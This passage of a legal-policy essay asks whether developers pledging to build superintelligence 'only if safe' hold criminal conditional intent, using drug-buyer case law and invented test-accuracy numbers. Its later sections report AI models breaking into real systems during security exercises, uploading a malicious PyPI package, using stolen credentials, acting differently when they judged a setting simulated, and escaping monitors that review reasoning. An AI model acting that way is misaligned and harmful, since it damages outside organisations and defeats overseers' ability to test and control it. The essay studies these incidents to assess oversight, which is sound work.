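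The Law Commission agreed with the court. It argued that even "if the coast is clear" calls for judgement, since a man who had spent the night in the bank's doorway might put off one robber but not another. In its view, an intention can be just a "possibly, quite weak" provisional conclusion about what to do, and need not be a solemn commitment. A robber who has joined the plan but may lose his nerve outside the bank therefore has an intention to rob, while a man who says he will decide on the morning of the robbery whether to join does not.

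On this view, a developer that has decided to build superintelligence if it is safe cannot deny its intention on the ground that somebody must judge what "safe" means. The visitor in *Reed* also had to make a difficult judgement about each person he met. The developer would have to show that even after a convincing demonstration of safety, it would still have to decide whether to build.

### Drug buyers who wanted to see the goods

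American judges reached similar results in cases about buyers. In *United States v. Dworken* (1988), heard by the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of New England, undercover agents had offered to sell Jay Dworken about 20 tons of marijuana that didn't exist. He agreed to act as a broker and brought a series of possible buyers to a hotel in Portland, Maine. One of them, Steven Rogove, came from New York with a partner who said that "it comes down to the product, and price". The two men inspected a sample, turned down a price of $360 a pound and offered $320.

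They went home without a deal, but Rogove soon called again. He offered to buy 12,500 pounds at $290 a pound and boasted that he had $3.5 million available. The deal collapsed because he would not bring the money to Maine and the agents would not complete the sale in New York. A jury convicted him of attempting to possess marijuana with intent to distribute it.

Rogove argued on appeal that his intent had been only provisional, since he and the agents never agreed on terms. Judge Frank Coffin replied that the intent behind every uncompleted crime depends on conditions, and he too gave the example of people who will rob a bank only if there are no police around. He held that a buyer is guilty if he reasonably believed his conditions would be met. Coffin thought Rogove should have gone free if he had been willing to pay only three cents a kilogram, because he would have had virtually no chance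 of a deal. He also thought the case would have been much harder if Rogove had merely come to Maine, heard the offer, rejected it and left.

Coffin took the idea from the First Circuit's *United States v. Anello* (1985), an appeal of convictions for conspiring to trade in smuggled marijuana. As the First Circuit summarised *Anello* in *Dworken*, virtually all agreements are conditional to some extent, so judges should consider how likely the condition was to be met.

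Agreeing only to negotiate a deal, however, is not enough for a conspiracy. In *United States v. Melchor-Lopez* (1980), prosecutors charged two men with conspiring to import heroin and cocaine, but the Ninth Circuit found that one of them, Gregory Kommatas, had agreed only to negotiate a purchase. Rogove had gone well beyond that. He knew what he wanted and what he would pay, and he would have bought the marijuana if the agents had accepted his terms.

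Probability matters more under the American test than under the English one. An executive who thinks there is a one in fifty chance of ever proving superintelligence safe could argue in a Boston court that she did not reasonably expect her condition to be met. In London, she would have to persuade the court that the condition was fanciful, which would be difficult if her company was spending billions to try to meet it.

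Rogove also claimed that he had abandoned the attempt. The *Model Penal Code* allows this defence only if the person gives up the criminal purpose completely and voluntarily, and postponing the crime to wait for a better opportunity does not count. The First Circuit said that Rogove had been "merely unsatisfied" with the terms. A developer might cancel a training run after a worrying test but still intend to build superintelligence when a better method turns up. Its reason for stopping would be more admirable than Rogove's, but under the Code's rule it would only have postponed its plan.

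### Three developers waiting for an answer

Two tests decide most of these cases. The first is whether the plan includes the offence if everything goes as the person intends, which is true of the bank robbery but not the drive to Edinburgh. The second is whether the person has already decided what to do if the inspection goes well. Rogove had, unlike the man who will make up his mind on the morning of the robbery. The tests give different results for three kinds of developer.

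A company might employ mathematicians and run small experiments to *study whether a safe superintelligence is possible*, and its board might agree to discuss what to do once the results are in. This company has not formed an intention to build, because the board would still have to decide whether to build even if the results were favourable. Since nothing dangerous exists yet, deciding not to build would still prevent all the harm that the company's own superintelligence could do, although other companies might use what it had published.

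If the board has already resolved to build superintelligence as soon as the mathematicians judge it safe, the company has the same kind of intention as the robbers who are waiting for a safe moment, even if its day-to-day research is the same as that of a company that hasn't decided. To commit an offence, it would still have to do something the law forbids, but under the British draft that might include research designed to make superintelligence easier to develop. An agreement among the directors to build superintelligence might also be enough for a charge of conspiracy.

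A company might be *building components while it awaits an answer*. It constructs data centres, develops training methods and trains weaker models that it could later extend, while another team works on alignment. If it has already decided to put everything together once that team succeeds, it has formed its intention, and the closest comparison is with the bomb-makers in *O'Hadhmaill*, who were also preparing for an occasion that might never come. The comparison is harsh, because the IRA members planned to cause explosions and the developer hopes to do good, but the plans have the same structure.

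The company might still escape a charge of *attempting* to develop superintelligence. In England, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", and the Law Commission notes that this limits how often conditional intent can arise. Building a data centre years before the final training run may well be mere preparation. The company would be more at risk from a charge of conspiracy or from the British draft's offence of making superintelligence easier to develop, since neither requires it to have gone beyond preparation.

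As long as the components remain separate, the safety condition can still prevent the company from creating a dangerous superintelligence, but it cannot undo the other effects of the work. Bombs in a cellar can go off by accident or fall into somebody else's hands. Similarly, thieves could steal the company's models and training methods, or a new owner could use them without waiting for the alignment team.

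The hardest case is a company that must build the system to test it. Suppose its engineers believe that no theory or small experiment can show whether a superintelligence is safe. They promise to test the system in a sealed building and destroy it if it fails.

The man in *Easom* could look in the handbag before deciding whether to steal, because looking is not theft. Under a ban on developing superintelligence, the company cannot look first, because it has to commit the offence to carry out the inspection.

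The company now intends to build the system, and that intention is no longer conditional on safety. If it took "we will build it only if it is safe" literally, and could learn whether the system was safe only by building it, it could never begin. Once it decides to build in order to find out, its condition applies only to what it does with the system afterwards, just as the unlicensed distiller's condition that a laboratory pass his whisky applies only to selling it.

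It is also doubtful that the condition can prevent harm. If the harm is that a superintelligence exists, it has happened by the time the test begins. Preventing a loss of control, if that is the harm, depends on whether the engineers can contain and destroy a system that fails. Under the British draft's definition, a superintelligence can neutralise or get around the army, the intelligence services or the police. A company that promises to switch off such a system if it proves hostile is therefore promising to control something that the state might not be able to control. The system could also do damage during the test, as the OpenAI agents did when they hacked Hugging Face in search of answers to a task.

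The company could try to avoid this problem by testing a weaker AI model first. Rogove could judge all 20 tons of marijuana from a sample of the bales, but a weaker model is not a sample of a stronger one. It may lack the abilities that would make a superintelligence dangerous, so it could pass every test without showing how its successor would behave.

The company could keep its condition on building if it had a mathematical proof that a design was safe, or other strong evidence that did not require the finished system. It would then be in the same position as the company that builds components and waits. Otherwise it might proceed in small steps, testing each model before training a slightly stronger one. This would be more careful than building a superintelligence in one step, and the company might learn enough along the way to stop. But however small the steps, the company would have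 to rely on tests of a system that was not yet superintelligent when it took the step that first produced a superintelligence.

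## Who decides that a system is safe, and how often they would be wrong

A developer that will build superintelligence only if it is safe has to rely on somebody's judgement that it is. If that judgement is poor, the condition gives the public little protection, however sincerely the developer means it.

### Four meanings of "safe"

An executive who says "only if it is safe" might mean that the system really is safe, that her company believes it is, that it has passed the company's test, or that an outside body has certified it. A dangerous system can meet all of the last three conditions.

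If the harm is a superintelligence that people cannot control, only the system's actual safety rules it out by definition. But nobody can act directly on whether a system is actually safe. The executive has to decide using only her staff's beliefs, some test results and perhaps a certificate.

A company's belief about whether a system is safe can differ from the test result. One system might narrowly fail a test that the executive thinks is too strict. Another might pass, but she suspects that it recognised the test and behaved better than usual. A company that goes by the test would build only the second system, and a company that goes by its own beliefs would build only the first. Outsiders can check a test result more easily than a belief, but the company can base its belief on everything it knows, including its doubts about the test. A cautious company would build a system only if it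 passed the test and the company also believed it was safe.

English law excuses some honest mistakes only if they are reasonable. Under the Theft Act 1968, someone who takes a coat because he honestly believes he has a legal right to it is not dishonest, even if his belief is unreasonable. Under the Sexual Offences Act 2003, a man who wrongly believes that a woman consents can be guilty of rape unless his belief is reasonable, and jurors must consider any steps he took to find out. The stricter rule makes sense for rape because the harm is grave and the man can easily ask.

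A mistake about superintelligence could be worse than either, which is a good reason to require that a developer's belief in its safety be at least reasonable. But a developer cannot rely on a system's own answer about whether it is safe. A man who cannot tell whether a woman consents has to leave her alone, and the equivalent rule for a developer that cannot tell whether a system is safe would be not to build it.

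A developer's sincere belief that the system is safe might be enough for the *Model Penal Code*'s exception. But if the condition has to actually prevent the harm, a belief, a test or a certificate would help the developer only if it was rarely wrong.

### A test with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs for a superintelligence, 200 safe and 800 unsafe. Engineers test each design before anyone builds it, and the test passes 90 per cent of the safe designs and 10 per cent of the unsafe ones. It therefore passes 260 designs, 180 safe and 80 unsafe, so about 31 per cent of the designs that pass are unsafe.

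In this example, a design that passes a "90 per cent accurate" test still has about a 30 per cent chance of being unsafe, because there were four times as many unsafe designs as safe ones before testing. A developer that heard only the accuracy figure might think the risk was 10 per cent. The table shows the risk for other numbers.

| Safe designs among 1,000 | Safe designs that pass | Unsafe designs that pass | Total that pass | Unsafe share of those that pass |
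|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90% | 10% | 260 | 31% |
| 500 | 90% | 10% | 500 | 10% |
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 140 | 68% |
| 200 | 99% | 10% | 278 | 29% |
| 200 | 90% | 1% | 188 | 4% |

Given the same test result, an optimist who thinks half of all designs are safe could put the risk that this one is unsafe at 10 per cent, while a pessimist who thinks one in twenty is safe could put it at 68 per cent. Neither could prove the other wrong, because nobody knows how many designs are safe. To reduce the risk much, the test has to pass fewer unsafe designs, since making it better at recognising safe ones hardly helps. To bring the original 31 per cent down to one in a thousand, it could pass only about one unsafe design in 4,400.

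The risk also depends on what the developer does when a design fails the test. A developer that picks one design at random and gives up if it fails has an 8 per cent chance of building an unsafe superintelligence. If it keeps picking new designs until one passes, as a company set on building superintelligence might, the chance is 31 per cent. The chance could be higher still if engineers keep adjusting a failed design until it passes, because they may remove whatever the test detects without removing the danger.

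A developer that relies on this test may still want only a safe superintelligence, just as a surgeon who performs an operation that kills three patients in ten is trying to save all of them. If the law banned only unsafe superintelligence, a developer that sincerely relied on the test would probably lack the prohibited purpose. It would also not know that it was building an unsafe system, because a 31 per cent chance is far from practical certainty. But if the *Model Penal Code*'s exception requires a condition that prevents the harm, this condition does not qualify, because the test passes four unsafe designs for every nine safe ones.

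The case against the developer would be stronger if recklessness were enough for guilt. A 31 per cent chance of creating something that nobody can control is a substantial risk, and even a 1 per cent chance would be if everyone could die. The developer might argue that the possible benefits justify the risk, as they can in surgery. But a surgeon's patients have agreed to the operation and may die without it, whereas most of the people the developer puts at risk have not agreed to it.

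Under a ban on *all* superintelligence, the relevant risk is that the developer will build one, safe or not, and even a perfect safety test would not reduce that risk. Under ControlAI's draft bill, judges would consider how foreseeable the risk was and whether the defendant ignored "warnings, test results, or other indicators of risk". The most important test results would then be those that measure how capable a model is, rather than how well it behaves.

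### What tests of advanced models have missed

Nobody can measure these error rates for superintelligence, because that would require a set of superintelligent systems already known to be safe or unsafe. Researchers have only their experience with weaker models, and some of it in 2026 was discouraging.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' computers during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's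 database.

Anthropic had seen no sign of misbehaviour this serious in its checks before release. It had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted network. It has since added one, but thinks that other gaps probably remain. It says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use is "an open research problem".

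When Anthropic recreated the PyPI exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. On the real internet they might have behaved better, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

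The opposite error would be more dangerous, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only until the test ends. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Developers also use AI models to monitor the actions and written reasoning of other AI models. Anthropic found that its newest monitors for blocking dangerous actions reliably caught the kind of behaviour seen in the incidents. But another set of monitors, which review the written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the PyPI incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

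This kind of monitoring is getting harder. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tests advanced models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

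UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces an earlier AISI report that divides oversight into auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. A developer that has promised not to *build* an unsafe superintelligence cannot wait for monitoring or an investigation to correct a mistake, because it has to judge correctly whether the system will be safe before there is a finished one to audit.

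### How developers rate their own risks

Anthropic has published several estimates of the risk that its models will cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The following spring Anthropic still rated it very low, but higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company raised its rating to "low" in August 2026. Anthropic kept that rating in its September *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and wrote that recent incidents had made it less certain.

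The calculation above needs a probability, and "low" does not specify one. A one in a thousand chance of catastrophe might seem low, and so might one in twenty to somebody who thought the alternatives were worse. The ratings also concern models that Anthropic already had, so we cannot infer from them what risk it would accept from a superintelligence.

Anthropic has also become less sure of some of its judgements. In a passage quoted by Axios about an unreleased model, Model 2, the company said its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A developer can hardly use a test to decide when to stop if the test no longer distinguishes a strong model from a stronger one.

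METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer can therefore set a limit in good faith and still not recognise that its models have passed it.

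Companies that publish such estimates are more open than companies that don't, but the estimates could be used against them in court. A company that has written that its models might cause a catastrophe can hardly deny knowing about the risk. The British draft also covers people who never considered the risk, so it gives companies less reason to avoid assessing it.

Prosecutors would still have to show that the risk was unjustified. In November, more than 1,000 people signed a statement, led by the Center for AI Safety, about the risks Anthropic is taking. The center's newsletter reported it under a headline accusing the company of recklessness (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). In court, Anthropic would presumably answer that if it alone stopped, more careless companies would take the lead. Jurors would then have to decide whether a law-abiding company would have taken the same risk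 for that reason.

### Asking somebody outside the company

A developer that judges its own system stands to lose years of work and a great deal of money if it finds the system unsafe. An outside body has less reason to fool itself, but it will not be more accurate unless it can see things the developer missed.

Suppose a certifier in the invented example applies a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent. Only 162 safe designs and 8 unsafe ones would pass both, so the unsafe share would fall from 31 per cent to less than 5 per cent. But if the certifier repeated the developer's own test, or used another with the same blind spots, all 80 unsafe designs that passed the first test could pass the second. For example, a certifier would also have missed the problem with Mythos 5 if nobody had thought of an exercise like the one that exposed it.

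Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for evaluators who are expert in testing advanced models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Some earlier reviewers had much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a safety certificate would be weak evidence if the company could suppress a reviewer's refusal to grant one.

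Better access still doesn't let the reviewers decide whether a system is built. The company can build it even if they conclude that it is dangerous. The condition "only if an outside body certifies it" has no force unless the company has also committed to accepting a refusal.

Official bodies make mistakes too. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in a security exercise it gave Mythos 5. In nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

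ControlAI's draft would let the responsible minister, the Secretary of State, set official methods and thresholds for judging whether a model's dangerous skills have materially improved. The results would count as evidence but would not be conclusive. The legal test is whether an expert would see a meaningful increase, so a company could not rely on an official score alone if experts thought it was misleading.

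### Would the developer really stop?

Even a very accurate test protects nobody if the developer ignores the result. The most convincing evidence that a safety condition binds the developer is that an outsider can enforce it. If a regulator can cut off a company's computing power, or a contract lets an outside body end a training run, jurors do not have to rely on the executives' promises.

A stated threshold is weaker evidence but still useful, because a company that writes down which result would make it stop has less room to explain away a bad one. The company also has to make sure that its precautions are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that safeguards Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on the contractor chats until April 2026.

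A company's past decision to stop is good evidence if it had strong reasons to carry on. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest security exercises after the incident with Mythos 5. AISI promised to tighten internet access, monitor the exercises in real time and rethink their design before resuming. It made those changes and restarted most of its testing about two months later. But AISI is a public body with no investors or competitors, so stopping was probably easier for it than it would be for a developer.

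Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Anthropic's decision not to release Model 2 is weaker evidence of caution, because the company said it routinely trains experimental models that it never means to release. Its staff were already using Model 2 heavily. Both decisions were about release, so they are limited evidence of what either company would do about building a superintelligence.

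An exception for competitors can undo most of the good that a safety condition does. Suppose the developer in the invented example tests a single design, but would build it despite a failed test if a careless rival were about to overtake it. If there is an even chance of that, the probability that it builds an unsafe superintelligence rises from 8 to 44 per cent, because the developer would still have a 50 per cent chance of building an unsafe design that failed. The exception adds far more danger than the test's mistakes do. The developer may be sincere, but it intends to build if the design passes or if a careless rival is about to overtake it.

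A company's freedom to revise its safety condition is different, because everyone can change their mind. A burglar who might lose his nerve still intends to steal, and a company that might abandon its condition next year can still hold it today. If the company changed its policy in 2029, a court considering a 2028 training run could not infer from the change that the company had been lying. The change would be more suspicious if the company had dropped the condition as soon as it became expensive.

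A stronger objection to the claim that the condition would prevent harm is that the developer can revise it. A man on a diet may lock up his biscuits and sincerely intend not to eat them, but if he keeps the key, the lock gives little assurance that he won't. Investors and rivals also give a developer many reasons to relax a safety condition and few to tighten it.

### What jurors would have to work out

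In his *Holloway* dissent, Scalia worried about proof and warned that jurors would wander through "would-a, could-a, should-a" land. Few trials would have an accomplice like Holloway's to describe the plan, so he expected each jury to decide for itself whether to take the threat "Your car or your life" at face value.

Jurors in a developer's case would have to imagine what its executives would do if the tests failed while investors were impatient and a rival was close behind. The executives might not know themselves. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own models. It first reported that they had attacked real computers because they believed they were in a simulation, and in September it regretted relying on what the models said they believed. By then it had rerun parts of the PyPI incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and found that Mythos 5 usually carried on until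 the evidence was unambiguous. Jurors have as much reason to be wary of what executives say about their own intentions, but they cannot rerun a company's decision with a failed test.

The reply to Scalia is that jurors often judge unfinished plans, as they do when they convict a burglar who was caught before he could steal anything. Stevens also required proof beyond a reasonable doubt of what the carjacker would have done, so jurors could not convict on a guess.

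A company also leaves far more evidence than a carjacker. Jurors could read what its managers wrote to each other the last time a test went badly, and find out whether anyone lost a bonus for delaying a launch. Testimony from an accomplice, which Scalia thought rare, might be easier to get in a company with thousands of employees, some of whom will have left because they disagreed with its decisions.

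If the evidence were still inconclusive, the outcome would depend on which side had the burden of proof. If prosecutors have to prove that the company would have built superintelligence whether or not it was safe, jurors who cannot decide should acquit. Legislators could instead make the company prove that its safety condition was genuine, in which case the same doubt would lead to a conviction. Section 22 of the British draft similarly makes individuals prove that they had no intention of taking part in an offence.
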